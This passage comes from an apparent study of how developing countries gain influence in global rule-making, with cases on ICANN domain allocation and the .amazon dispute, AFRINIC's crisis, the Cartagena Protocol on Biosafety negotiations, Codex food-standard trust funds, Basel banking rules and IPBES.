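Approvals for support rose from one to 56, but the combined share of applications from Africa and Latin America fell from 2.1% to 1.7%. Support may still have helped in Africa, where seven approved applicants is a large number relative to a total of 16. It seems to have had almost no effect in Latin America. Another 99 organisations began requesting support but never submitted a request.

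These figures are based on where applicants filed their papers. One successful applicant, with founders in the United States and Brazil, explained in a comment under Murphy's article that they had set up in the United States for its legal certainty and charitable funding. Latin America's number is therefore a little too low. Africa's number for 2012 may overstate how widely the continent took part, because several of the applications came from one South African media group that wanted its brands as domain endings.

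The low numbers probably have more to do with the difficulty of running a domain ending as a business than with the application fee. The owner also has to pay ICANN about $25,000 a year, hire a technical operator and find customers, in markets where many firms trade through Facebook or WhatsApp. A successful applicant gains only a little influence, because it joins the group that represents registries in ICANN's policy-making alongside much larger companies. A country that wants a say in the rules could spend the same money on several years of an expert's time.

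### The dispute over .amazon

Amazon, the American retailer, applied for the .amazon top-level domain in 2012. Brazil and Peru, two of the eight countries that share the Amazon basin, objected that a company should not have exclusive control of the region's name.

ICANN's rules already protected some geographical names. An application for the name of a listed region needed the support of at least 60% of its governments, which gave African states real power over .africa. The African Union backed one applicant, whose .africa domain went live in 2017 after a long legal fight with a rival. But the Amazon was not on ICANN's lists, so Brazil and Peru had to work through the Governmental Advisory Committee. The clothing company Patagonia withdrew its application in 2013 after similar objections from Argentina and Chile.

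In April 2013 the United States prevented the committee from reaching consensus against Amazon's application. In July it stood aside, and the committee advised ICANN to refuse the application, without giving reasons. ICANN's board refused it in May 2014. Amazon took the decision to an independent review. In 2017 a majority of the three panellists ruled that the board had deferred too much to the governments and should have judged for itself whether they had good public-interest reasons.

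Talks between Amazon and the eight governments then failed. The governments wanted a share in running the domain, but Amazon offered them a few names and some other benefits. In May 2019 ICANN let the application proceed, and .amazon went live in 2020. Amazon agreed to block up to 1,500 names that matter to the region's cultures and to let each of the eight states use one address for non-commercial purposes.

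Government advice delayed the decision for about six years and won some concessions. Brazil lost despite having experienced internet diplomats, because the rules allowed a company to demand reasons that the committee had never written down. ICANN's bylaws now require its advisory committees to explain their advice, which makes drafting skill more valuable. African governments had an easier task, because the rule that protected their region's name existed before anyone applied.

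### Building expertise in Africa

In 2002 African network operators got their internet addresses from registries that served Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. The Ghanaian computer scientist Nii Quaynor, who advised the *Louder Voices* study, helped change that. From 2000 the African Network Operators' Group, which he co-founded, trained engineers in yearly workshops where they set up and ran real networks. In 2005 ICANN recognised AFRINIC, a registry for Africa based in Mauritius, and African engineers began to write the rules for sharing out the continent's addresses. When the older IPv4 addresses grew scarce, they agreed to ration what remained.

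Quaynor had also proposed, with Clement Dzidonu, measuring participation by the "footprint" that a country's policy work leaves in the forum itself and at national, regional and global level. African engineers left a large footprint at home, for example on the cost of connections. The UN's working group had complained that internet providers in developing countries paid the full price of international circuits. No treaty ever changed this, but engineers in Kenya and Nigeria had set up exchange points, where local networks pass traffic directly to each other instead of sending it through Europe and back.

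Michael Kende estimated in *Anchoring the African Internet Ecosystem* (2020) that the share of internet traffic staying local in Kenya and Nigeria rose from about 30% to 70% between 2012 and 2020. He put the annual savings at $6 million in Kenya and $40 million in Nigeria. Local engineers were only partly responsible, since large foreign companies also placed copies of their content on servers in Nairobi and Lagos. But those companies needed exchange points to connect to, and staff to run them.

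AFRINIC then nearly collapsed. Registries elsewhere ran out of the older addresses between 2011 and 2019, so Africa's remaining stock became valuable. In 2019 AFRINIC dismissed a senior employee over misappropriated addresses, and it later concluded from a review that about four million had been misappropriated. It also tried to take back more than six million addresses from Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles whose customers were mostly outside Africa. The company replied that its contract did not restrict where it could use them, and sued.

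In 2021 a court in Mauritius froze AFRINIC's bank accounts. The registry's board lost its quorum, and in 2023 the court appointed a receiver. An election in June 2025 failed amid a dispute over votes cast on behalf of members. Members elected a new board that September.

Technical skill couldn't prevent this, because AFRINIC's weaknesses were in its contracts, its internal controls and its budget for lawyers. However, developing countries can run such a body. Latin America's registry, based in Uruguay, has operated since 2002 without a similar breakdown. Addresses already in use in Africa continued to work throughout the crisis, and engineers trained at the workshops kept their skills. The five regional registries have been rewriting their shared rules, partly to settle what should happen when one of them fails. African operators now have a weaker voice in that discussion than they would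 with a healthy registry.

### Do open forums help those with few resources?

Supporters of "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, campaigners and engineers take part alongside governments, argue that it draws on expertise wherever it is. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* credits this model with helping the internet thrive. Low-capacity states have a particular reason to like it, because their one expert on network routing may work at a university, and a meeting of governments will hear from her only if a ministry puts her in its delegation. MacLean and colleagues found that many developing countries had skills they weren't using, partly because some organisations admitted only officials.

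Critics reply that open meetings are most useful to people whose employers pay them to attend. A company such as Google or Verisign can keep staff in an ICANN working group for years, while a volunteer in Kathmandu joins the same calls in the evening, unpaid and in a second language. This difference can be easy to miss because the meetings are open to everyone. The 2002 findings support the critics on attendance, since poorer countries were much more present in the ITU than in the open technical bodies. Some delegates at ICANN's Accra meeting said that their countries would find it easier to take part if governments had a full role.

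Defenders have two good answers. First, developing countries' presence in the ITU did not bring them matching influence either, so returning to meetings of governments would not solve the problem. Second, organisers can lower the cost of attending. The Internet Governance Forum lets people take part online, and nine of its first 19 physical meetings were in Africa, Latin America, India, Indonesia or Saudi Arabia. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have also formed around it. These steps make the discussion much cheaper to join, but none of these meetings makes decisions, so they can't make up for absence from the bodies that do.

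In 2017, 15 years after the study he co-wrote, Souter found that developing countries had become more vocal in UN debates. Many had also joined ICANN's advisory committee, but they were not prominent in its discussions. They still had very little influence on the internet's technical direction. There were also so many more forums that even rich governments found the schedule demanding. Openness seems to help most when a country already has engineers to spare, as Brazil and Kenya did. A vote is more useful to a country without them, but a vote in the ITU does not affect most internet standards.

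### The 2025 decision on the Forum

Governments gave the Internet Governance Forum a temporary mandate in Tunis and renewed it in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The Forum's future therefore came up again in the UN's 20-year review of the World Summit. Afnic, the French domain registry, reports that Kenya's ambassador to the UN, Ekitela Lokaale, was one of the two diplomats who led the talks.

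On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly made the Forum permanent in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), so the Forum's survival is no longer in question every decade. The resolution calls for a stable secretariat with proper staff but does not guarantee a set sum. Money must go through the UN's ordinary budget procedures, and the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a separate proposal on sustainable funding. The Forum still cannot issue binding decisions. The Assembly called on UN bodies to take the Forum's outcomes into account but did not oblige them to.

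The resolution asks the Forum to work on a dialogue among governments, with everyone else taking part. This could suit low-capacity states, whose officials often skip meetings that can't make decisions. It could also turn the Forum into another place where diplomats repeat national positions. Internet governance by states and governance by a wider mix of participants were still in tension when the Assembly adopted the text, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

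Some of the wording had hardly changed in 20 years. In 2005 the working group wrote that developing countries often found it expensive to take part in global policy and lacked the resources to build capacity. In 2025 governments recognised that many developing countries still faced "financial, technical and institutional constraints". Over the same period the share of people worldwide using the internet rose from just over 15% to 74%, but reached only 23% in low-income countries. The next high-level review is due in 2035.

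## How did developing countries shape the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety?

Developing countries mostly sought influence over bodies that others had created in internet governance, but on genetically modified organisms they asked for a new treaty and got one. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, adopted in January 2000, covers the movement of "living modified organisms" between countries. These are living things, such as seeds, with genes altered by modern biotechnology. Before the first shipment of modified seed for planting, the exporter must give the importing government evidence about the seed and wait for a decision.

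The Cartagena Protocol lets poor countries demand evidence, and climate and internet agreements give them no comparable right. But exporters kept most of their trade in modified crops out of the Protocol's procedure for doing this, and many importing countries have lacked the laws and staff to use it.

### Why exporters knew most

In 1999 the United States grew 72% of the world's genetically modified crops by area, according to Paul Hagen's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*. Argentina and Canada grew nearly all the rest. The companies that developed the seeds held the test results, and the regulators experienced in reading them worked in the same few countries. The fullest history of the talks, Bail, Falkner and Marquard's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2002), includes chapters by participants. One of these, Enright's *United States*, describes most developing countries as new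 to the technology and doubtful that they could assess it properly.

Exporters also understood the grain trade better. Canadian farmers' modified canola went into the same silos as ordinary canola, so requiring separate shipments would have been expensive. One complaint in the book's Canadian account is that most negotiators were unfamiliar with this trade.

However, their knowledge didn't settle the main question of who should decide when the evidence is incomplete. Delegates argued over this because, as Robert Falkner points out in his opening chapter, nobody had evidence of environmental damage from these organisms and scientists disagreed about the risks. If the decision is a technical matter, the countries with laboratories have the strongest say, but if it is a political one, every government can decide for itself how much risk to accept.

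### Malaysia's proposal and Africa's draft

The idea of prior consent came from Malaysia, which proposed it in November 1991 during talks on the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Veit Koester, a Danish official who later chaired the protocol talks, gives this account in the CBD Secretariat's *From Negotiation to Implementation* (2003). Several developing countries feared that companies would use them as a testing ground. The United States, with Japan's support, said special rules were unnecessary and would interfere with trade. The 1992 convention only required its parties to consider whether they needed a protocol. Malaysia accepted this weak wording on condition that the United States accept a "democratic and transparent" system for running the convention's fund.

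Governments agreed in 1995 to negotiate the protocol, and the first session took place in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 1996. The secretariat could not write a first draft for political reasons, so the negotiators worked from texts that governments sent in. This gave an advantage to delegations that arrived with written articles. The African countries asked Ethiopia to prepare a complete draft protocol, and Falkner describes the African proposal as the most far-reaching.

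The man in charge was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, a biologist from Addis Ababa University who had represented Ethiopia since 1991. His *Biosafety negotiations* describes how his side made up for its lack of money. The Third World Network helped to organise a workshop at which African delegates revised and adopted the draft. Telephone links between African capitals were so poor that the Gaia Foundation, a London charity, relayed messages among them. Academics and research institutes also helped. The arrangement was similar to the one the small island states had with their lawyers and scientists, but looser.

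Some delegates assumed that Greenpeace or the Third World Network had written the African text. Egziabher denies this but says that his team benefited from many comments. He isn't neutral, but African governments adopted the draft and then had to defend it in the talks. A more serious concern is that the advisers had strong views. The Third World Network was critical of genetic engineering, so a government that hoped to grow modified crops would have found its advice less useful.

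The common position was also hard to hold. Egziabher recalls that the head of South Africa's delegation kept obstructing African meetings to promote unregulated trade. Other delegates wanted to break with South Africa, but Egziabher persuaded them to wait, and the South African government eventually withdrew the official.

### The collapse at Cartagena

When delegates from 138 governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 for the last scheduled session, the draft still had 500 to 600 passages in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Five groups emerged at the session.

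| Group | Members | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Group | Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, United States, Uruguay | Keeping grain exports moving |
| Like-Minded Group | Most other developing countries, including China | Prior agreement for every living modified organism |
| European Union | Its member states | Importers' freedom to take precautions, without a clash with trade rules |
| Compromise Group | Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland | A text that all sides could accept |
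| Central and Eastern Europe | Countries of the region | Wide coverage |

Time ran short, so Koester wrote a compromise text, and a few selected countries discussed it in private. More than 50 governments then objected to the text, the process or both, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999). Mauritius complained that the chair had forced the text on delegates. Besides the shortage of scientists, some participants saw another problem, which was that there were too many technical experts and too few professional negotiators.

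Colombia's environment minister, Juan Mayr, then took over and sat ten negotiators around one table. By his count, five spoke for the Like-Minded Group, two for the Miami Group and one for each of the others. Any delegate could watch, and by the last night there was standing room only. Egziabher says the chief negotiators of the Miami Group and the Europeans were making a deal with each other until he told them it would be worthless without him. He was right because the treaty needed consensus, and his seat at the table let him use that rule in time.

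In the early hours of 24 February, every group except the Miami Group accepted a package from the European Union. Canada refused on the Miami Group's behalf, and Mayr suspended the meeting.

### Agreement in Montreal

Mayr continued the small-group format in Vienna that September. Spokespeople for the five groups sat at a round table and drew coloured balls from a bag to decide who would speak first. The format helped small delegations, because one person could speak for many countries and nobody had to cover a dozen drafting groups. It also gave more than a hundred developing countries the same formal weight as six exporters.

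In Vienna, Egziabher won his main argument over scope by reading the draft closely, without any new biological evidence. Under the Cartagena draft, only two or three named articles would have applied to modified organisms used as medicines, kept in laboratories or passing through a country. He pointed out that the article setting up the meeting of the parties was not among them, so the parties could never discuss those organisms, whatever scientists discovered later. Delegates spent a day trying to list which articles should apply to what, found the lists unworkable and accepted that these organisms should be exempt only from the prior-agreement procedure.

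When the full conference resumed in Montreal in January 2000, Mayr allowed no more than two drafting groups to meet at once. Ethiopia asked him to merge the groups on scope and grain, and two days later he did. Cameroon's ambassador, Philemon Yang, chaired the group on trade rules and precaution, so a Like-Minded delegate wrote the drafts on two of the hardest subjects. Governments adopted the protocol at 4:50 a.m. on 29 January, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000).

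Because the reporters summarised each version, it is possible to see what changed.

| Subject | Draft at Cartagena | EU package that the Miami Group refused | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Several categories mostly outside the protocol | Little change | Nearly all living modified organisms, except most medicines for people |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | Outside the prior-agreement procedure | Parties to decide later | A separate, weaker procedure |
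| Refusing an import without full scientific certainty | Allowed | Clause deleted | Allowed, for seed and grain |
| Existing trade obligations | Unaffected, unless serious damage to biodiversity would result | Article deleted, general wording in the preamble | Three clauses in the preamble |
| Socio-economic considerations | Allowed within limits | No change | Almost no change |
| Liability | Rules to follow, aiming for four years | No change | No change |

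The Like-Minded Group had been ready to accept a package without the clause on scientific uncertainty. The Miami Group rejected that package, which saved one of the developing countries' main demands. Both sides preferred the later text. Egziabher thought his group got more than he had expected to salvage after Cartagena. Loy (2000), the head of the American delegation, called the later text "a major improvement" in *Press Statement Upon Adoption of the Biosafety Protocol*.

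By then European consumers were also turning against modified food, and European regulators had stopped approving new crops in 1998. The European Union, the Compromise Group and Central and Eastern Europe supported the Like-Minded Group on precaution. The Europeans opposed the Like-Minded Group on medicines, and it lost. Its demands on socio-economic effects and liability made no progress after Cartagena. The argument about scope is the best evidence that it had influence without European support, since by Egziabher's account the Europeans would have preferred not to reopen the subject.

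### Who has to produce the evidence

The protocol's central procedure is "advance informed agreement". For example, a company might want to sell insect-resistant maize seed in a country whose environment ministry employs three biologists.

1. The exporter notifies the ministry in writing. The notification describes the genetic change and the intended use, includes any existing risk assessment, and states whether the exporting country has approved the seed.
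2. The ministry has 90 days to acknowledge the notification.
3. It then has 270 days from receipt to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. If it doesn't reply, the company may not treat its silence as consent.
4. The ministry can require the company to carry out the risk assessment and pay for it.

Without the protocol, trade rules would put more of the work on the ministry. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that restricts an import to protect health or crops normally has to justify the restriction with a risk assessment, which a country with three biologists may be unable to produce. Under the protocol, the company has to supply evidence before it ships anything, a duty that no treaty places on AI developers. The company also can't keep the summary of its risk assessment secret, so scientists elsewhere can help the ministry criticise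 it.

This shifts only part of the burden from the ministry to the company. The company chooses which studies to run and may have run them in another country. The ministry must give reasons for a refusal, so it needs someone who understands the file. An exporter can also ask for a review when new evidence appears, and the ministry then has 90 days to respond.

Developing countries made their largest concession on grain. They argued that any living organism might escape, whatever its buyer intended, which was reasonable because a farmer can plant a maize kernel sold as food. But grain made up the bulk of the Miami Group's modified exports, according to the Third World Network, and the group would not accept the full procedure for it. Instead, a government that approves a modified grain for its own market must report the approval to an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Other countries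 can then restrict imports under their own laws, so their ministries have to watch the database and need a law to apply. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will decide case by case after a risk assessment.

The last dispute in Montreal was over the papers that accompany grain. They only have to state that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms, which doesn't tell an importer which ones to test for. Falkner and Gupta's *Implementing the Biosafety Protocol* called better identification rules the parties' most urgent task, because importers need them to assess risks. Exporters objected to the cost of testing and separating bulk cargoes. In 2006 the parties compromised, asking for clearer labels where the exporter already knows the contents and keeping "may contain" for the rest.

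### Precaution and trade rules

The Miami Group wanted precaution mentioned only in the preamble, the objective and an annex. The Like-Minded Group insisted on putting it in the article on import decisions, and succeeded. Under the final text, a lack of scientific certainty about possible harm does not prevent a government from acting to avoid or reduce that harm. This matters most to countries that can't fill gaps in the evidence themselves, since a lack of studies could otherwise be treated as a reason to allow the import.

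The preamble is less clear. One clause says the protocol doesn't change governments' existing obligations, and the next says this doesn't make the protocol subordinate to other agreements. The US State Department (2000) read this as leaving WTO rules untouched. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's delays in approving modified crops, a WTO panel declined in 2006 to apply the protocol because those countries weren't parties to it.

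Mexico had a similar difficulty in December 2024, when a panel under its trade agreement with the United States and Canada ruled against its restrictions on genetically modified maize, largely because Mexico had not based them on a proper risk assessment. Mexico has many maize scientists, so a poorer country would be unlikely to do better. A government can act on incomplete evidence as a precaution, but a trade panel may still ask to see its analysis.

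### Socio-economic effects and liability

Developing countries also wanted to consider how modified crops would affect farmers and communities. Richer countries replied that these effects were hard to measure and varied from place to place. They also feared that governments would use such effects as an excuse to protect domestic producers. That was a fair concern, because almost any import threatens somebody's income.

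The resulting article lets governments consider socio-economic effects that arise from an organism's impact on biodiversity, as long as they respect their other international obligations. A ministry would struggle to use it to consider the loss to farmers who have to buy seed every year instead of saving it. Egziabher later called the article very weak and blamed pressure from industrialised countries. The parties were still adopting decisions on the subject in 2022, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity.

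Rules on liability took longer to agree. Many developing countries wanted the protocol to establish who pays when a modified organism causes damage, and some richer countries wanted no article on liability at all. In Cartagena the two sides settled for a promise to start work on rules and try to finish within four years. That period began at the first meeting of the parties in 2004, but governments did not adopt the resulting Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol until October 2010.

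The agreement deals with damage to biodiversity mainly through national authorities, which identify the company or person responsible, assess the damage and require that operator to contain or repair it. Xiang notes in *International Liability and Redress for Genetically Modified Organisms and Challenge for China's Biosafety Regulation* that governments chose this administrative approach over an international system of civil liability, which would have set common rules for suing a company for compensation. The agreement leaves such claims to national law.

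A low-capacity state is therefore again responsible for producing the evidence. To use the supplementary protocol, its officials must find the modified genes, trace them to an operator and show that they caused the harm. They also need a record of what the wild plants were like before. The prior-agreement procedure had placed much of this kind of work on the exporter. The supplementary protocol came into force only in 2018, and far fewer states have joined it than the main protocol.

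### Could states use their new rights?

The protocol came into force in September 2003, and more than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not. To use its procedures, a country needs a law, an office that receives notifications and people who can assess them. By 2003 more than 100 developing countries were drafting national biosafety frameworks with money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, mostly through a project run by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

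The fund's own evaluators reported in 2006 that the money had encouraged countries to ratify the protocol, but that much of the training in risk assessment had been too general. An introductory workshop doesn't prepare an official to question a company's statistics. Drafting a law was also easier than putting it into effect, which required a parliament to pass it and a finance ministry to pay for staff after the project ended. In 2016 the parties noted with concern that only about half of them had the necessary laws and procedures fully in place.

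When governments adopted the protocol, they also set up a roster of experts to advise developing countries on request, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Countries have made little use of it. Governments nominated the experts, so being listed was little evidence of a person's skill. Advice had to be paid for from voluntary contributions. A ministry also had to know enough to frame a request, and experts on a list, unlike the islands' advisers, don't follow its work from year to year.

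The Biosafety Clearing-House has been more useful. It holds laws, decisions and risk assessments from many countries, so an official can look up how others judged the same maize. But how complete the records are depends on what governments submit. Assessments from other climates also don't answer every question, as Egziabher pointed out in the CBD Secretariat's collection. A microbe that escapes from a factory in a cold country may die in winter, but it might survive indefinitely in the tropics. Many developing countries also have wild relatives of food crops that could pick up the modified genes.

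Gupta and Falkner's (2006) *The Influence of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* examined whether the protocol had changed debates and institutions in Mexico, China and South Africa, and found that concerns about trade and competitiveness were driving policy there. A later study of the same countries, *The limits of regulatory convergence*, found that they responded in distinctive ways to powerful outside influences. All three are leading biotechnology countries with their own scientists and companies, so they could choose what to take from the protocol. The studies can't show what happens where a foreign consultant writes the law and nobody is left to apply it.

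### Did the rules keep out useful crops?

Critics say the protocol encouraged poor countries to adopt rules so demanding that farmers lost access to helpful seeds. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued more broadly in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European attitudes and money kept genetically modified crops out of Africa.

Ethiopia is the critics' best example. In 2009 it passed a law that required prior agreement and rigorous socio-economic assessment for all modified organisms, even those for laboratory research. The law included much of what Egziabher's side had failed to get in Montreal. *Toward a workable biosafety system for regulating genetically modified organisms in Ethiopia* judged it unworkable. Applicants could not meet some of its conditions, and the foreign owners of Bt cotton, which makes its own insecticide, declined to work in Ethiopia.

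The government relaxed the law in August 2015 with the *Biosafety (Amendment) Proclamation* (Federal Negarit Gazette, 2015) and approved Bt cotton in 2018. In a 2020 open letter, Egziabher, then 80, urged the government to respect the protocol (*Ethiopia, others called upon to respect biosafety law*).

The protocol permitted Ethiopia's law but did not require it. Brazil and India, also parties, are among the largest growers of modified crops. Even *The status and impact of biosafety regulation in developing economies*, from ILSI, a scientific body long funded by industry, reports that every country growing these crops has a system for regulating them. A country without rules may therefore get no modified seed, or get it through smuggling.

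Local testing can also reveal problems missing from a company's file. Burkina Faso's cotton companies gave up Bt cotton from about 2016 because its shorter fibres sold for less, although the plants resisted insects. A risk assessment about biodiversity would not have covered this economic problem.

Egziabher argued in a SciDev.Net article that developing countries should base their systems on precaution and build the capacity to deal with the risks, however much it costs. This is hard to accept as it stands, because money for a gene-testing laboratory may come out of the budget for clinics. The case for precaution is stronger for a crop with wild relatives nearby, because its genes could spread to them irreversibly, than for cotton that farmers could stop planting after a bad season.

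### Synthetic biology

Since 2014, governments have discussed synthetic biology, the design of new or heavily altered organisms, at the convention's meetings. One of the most disputed subjects is the gene drive, an engineered piece of DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills mostly African children.

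Developing countries no longer have a single position. At the 2018 conference in Egypt, Bolivia and others wanted a halt to releases, but African negotiators resisted a moratorium that might block work on malaria. The compromise asked governments to apply a precautionary approach, assess risks case by case and, where appropriate, seek the free, prior and informed consent of communities that a release might affect. This non-binding request extended Malaysia's 1991 idea from states to communities.

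In 2022 governments set up an expert group to look for new developments that deserved attention. At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, they agreed to prepare an action plan on training and access to the technology, which African countries had pressed for. The protocol's parties also welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives.

African states now have more direct experience of the technology than they had of modified crops in 1996. In Burkina Faso, the research group Target Malaria released genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive in 2019, after the national biosafety agency approved the trial. It released a second strain in August 2025, and within weeks the government ordered the group to stop all work in the country.

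## Which mechanisms gave influence, and which only attendance?

Burkina Faso could halt the mosquito project because the insects were on its territory. Low-capacity states rarely have that kind of control over texts that governments and experts write in Geneva, Rome or Basel. They have depended there on mechanisms such as paid air fares, reserved seats, shared lawyers and rights of refusal.

Paid travel increased attendance but seldom changed a text by itself. States gained more influence when they could refuse something, when someone else had to supply the evidence, or when they arrived with a draft that others had to answer. Support for this ranking is uneven, and much of it comes from climate, the internet and biosafety. It can be checked against food standards, banking rules and biodiversity assessments.

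### Food standards: paying for travel, then for capacity

The UN's food and health agencies, FAO and WHO, created the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1962 to agree food standards. These standards matter to exporters because the World Trade Organization uses them as its reference on food safety. Many developing countries took little part, and the agencies blamed the cost of attending. They launched a fund, planned at $40 million over 12 years, to pay for delegates, according to UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum*.

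The fund began work in 2004. *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*, written for FAO by four consultants including Slorach and Kedera, reviews its first years and draws on visits to ten countries in Africa and Latin America. By December 2009, the halfway point, the fund had received $9.3 million, less than a quarter of the planned total, and had sent 1,168 participants from 129 countries to meetings.

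The average share of developing members attending each meeting of the committees on general subjects, such as labelling, rose from 17% in 2000–2003 to 25–27% in 2006–2008. The rate for industrialised members stayed between 60 and 70%, so the increase was not part of a general trend. But these figures combine the countries that the fund supported with those that paid their own way.

The fund also aimed to help countries put forward national positions and supply scientific data. Slorach and colleagues found some progress on positions and very little on data. They said developing countries already had a large part in "decision making" but a small part in "decision shaping". Developing members far outnumbered industrialised ones at the full Commission, which adopts standards by consensus and treats silence as agreement. But most of the content was settled before standards reached the Commission.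 Rich countries supplied most of the data and most of the experts who assessed the risks. Codex also often leaves the first draft of a standard to separate working groups. In 2008, fewer than 10% of developing members attended these groups, compared with 30–45% of industrialised members.

Data matter because a committee setting a limit on a contaminant looks at the levels in samples that countries have submitted, and usually prefers a limit that nearly all the samples would meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 950 rice samples from countries with clean soil, all below 0.2 milligrams of a metal per kilogram, and 50 from a country with volcanic soil, all above that level. A limit of 0.2 would pass 95% of the samples and fail that country's entire crop. If the country had submitted 500 samples, the same limit would fail about a third of the total, and the committee would probably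 consider a higher one. A higher limit is not always better, since people would eat more of the metal, but with only 50 samples the country can't make the case for one, however many delegates it sends.

The fund expected countries to pay a growing share and then to manage without it, after seven years for the poorest and three to five for the others. By the time of the review, 23 countries had lost support, 16 of them in Latin America, and attendance by some countries in the region fell. Others found money at home, as in Uruguay, where a state laboratory paid for the country's main Codex official to attend the Commission. FAO's *Report on Codex Alimentarius and Food Safety in the Region* (2010) records that Latin American governments complained in 2008 that the rules discriminated against their region, and asked for a study with a baseline from before the fund existed. The secretariat's attendance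 figures then went back to 2000, but nobody established a similar baseline for influence.

The first Codex Trust Fund paid for 2,359 participants in meetings and trained more than 1,100 people in total, according to FAO. A final evaluation ran from June 2014 to February 2015 to help FAO and WHO plan what should come next (WHO, 2025). In 2016 they started a second fund, which paid for national capacity instead of attendance and supported 43 projects in 62 countries. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits these projects with more proposals, national positions and data from poorer countries, but gives no figures for any of these.

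Capacity is easier to measure than influence. According to the Standards and Trade Development Facility (STDF), a related programme, its evaluators concluded in 2024 that it had increased capacity, which they measured by its contributions to laws, strategies and official structures. A new food safety law is a real result, but it doesn't show whether the country's officials later changed an international standard.

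Bhutan is the second fund's best case. It shared a project with India and Nepal from 2019, and at the closing meeting it decided to propose a standard for large cardamom, a spice that all three countries export. Bhutan chaired the working group, with India and Nepal as co-chairs. According to FAO's *CAC48 / Coming soon*, the spices committee had agreed the text by late 2025 and sent it forward for adoption, with the provisions on additives and labelling still pending. The evidence that the fund deserves credit comes from an interview with the Bhutanese official who chaired the group, and she had good reason to speak well of the fund's donors. India could probably have proposed the standard without help. Even so, a country of under a million people got its proposal onto the agenda and led the drafting.

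The second fund was meant to last 12 years. *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that by September 2025 it could start no new projects and had paused several. STDF (2026) records that participants in a Standards and Trade Development Facility meeting two months later discussed the fund's "impending closure", and that FAO told them the facility could not replace the fund. Bhutan will keep its trained officials for a while, but the next country in the queue may get nothing.

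### Banking rules: adding members

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets minimum standards for the capital and cash that banks should hold. Until 2009 its members came from 13 rich countries, ten of them European. After the financial crisis the G20 governments called for wider membership, and in 2009 the Committee added 14 jurisdictions. Ten were emerging economies: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The other four were Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. No low-income country joined, and South Africa is still the only African member.

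The enlargement therefore offers evidence about what a seat does for states that already have specialists. In a 2016 chapter, *Emerging Countries and Basel III: Why Is Engagement Still Low?*, the political economist Andrew Walter found that emerging countries still engaged little. Basel III was the Committee's main response to the crisis, and the Committee published the rules in December 2010, some 18 months after the last newcomers joined. The newcomers were working on drafts already under way, with regulators who had known one another for years. But many emerging economies also required their banks to hold more capital than the new minimum, so their regulators had little reason to contest the required levels, and their low engagement could reflect satisfaction as easily as weakness.

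Later evidence doesn't suggest that the newcomers soon caught up. The hardest dispute over the final part of Basel III, which the Committee settled in 2017, was mainly between Europeans and Americans, over how far banks could rely on their own risk models. In *Global Financial Regulation* (2019), a review of the reforms since the crisis, Emily Jones and Peter Knaack argue from qualitative research that regulators from a few rich countries still dominate standard-setting. Nobody has counted the clauses that new members changed, and the Committee's closed meetings would make that difficult.

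The new members did gain a way to check others. Since 2012, teams from member countries have reviewed whether each member's rules match the agreed standards. They judged China's and Brazil's rules compliant in 2013, and the European Union's "materially non-compliant" in 2014. So countries with a small part in writing the standards followed them more closely than some of the main drafters did. The reviewers could publish the European Union's grade but couldn't make it change its law.

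Low-income countries got one clear benefit without being members. Exporters there often depend on letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment for a shipment, and the new rules could make these guarantees more expensive. The World Bank and the World Trade Organization took up the problem, and the International Chamber of Commerce, a business association, collected data from banks on how rarely the guarantees caused losses. In October 2011 the Committee relaxed two rules, citing low-income countries' trade as the reason. This happened partly because large banks, which earned fees from this business, wanted the change too, and partly because the data on losses was available.

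Countries outside the Basel Committee often adopt its standards. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), by Jones and her colleagues, covers ten countries and one monetary union in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It found that most of them adopted Basel rules, often to reassure investors and foreign regulators, even where the rules suited local banks poorly. Ethiopia, which kept foreign banks out, largely did not.

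### Biodiversity: seats, fellows and other kinds of knowledge

IPBES reserves seats by region more strictly than most bodies. Its Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, which oversees the assessments, has 25 members, five from each UN region. *IPBES and Biodiversity Expertise* (2016), by Jasper Montana and Maud Borie, compares the interim panel with its 2015 successor. The quota guaranteed regional balance, but IPBES set no fixed numbers for gender or discipline, and men and natural scientists still predominated.

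The clearest case of influence at IPBES came through objections by governments. An early draft of its conceptual framework, the diagram and definitions that every assessment follows, relied on "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from nature. Bolivia and others objected that this language treated nature as a supplier to be priced. The version that governments approved in December 2013 puts "Mother Earth" beside biodiversity, and "nature's gifts" beside ecosystem services. *Framing global biodiversity* (Borie and Hulme, 2015) traces how this text was made. The change went beyond labels on a diagram, since assessors later organised their work around "nature's contributions to people", a broader category than services, and critics disputed the change in scientific journals.

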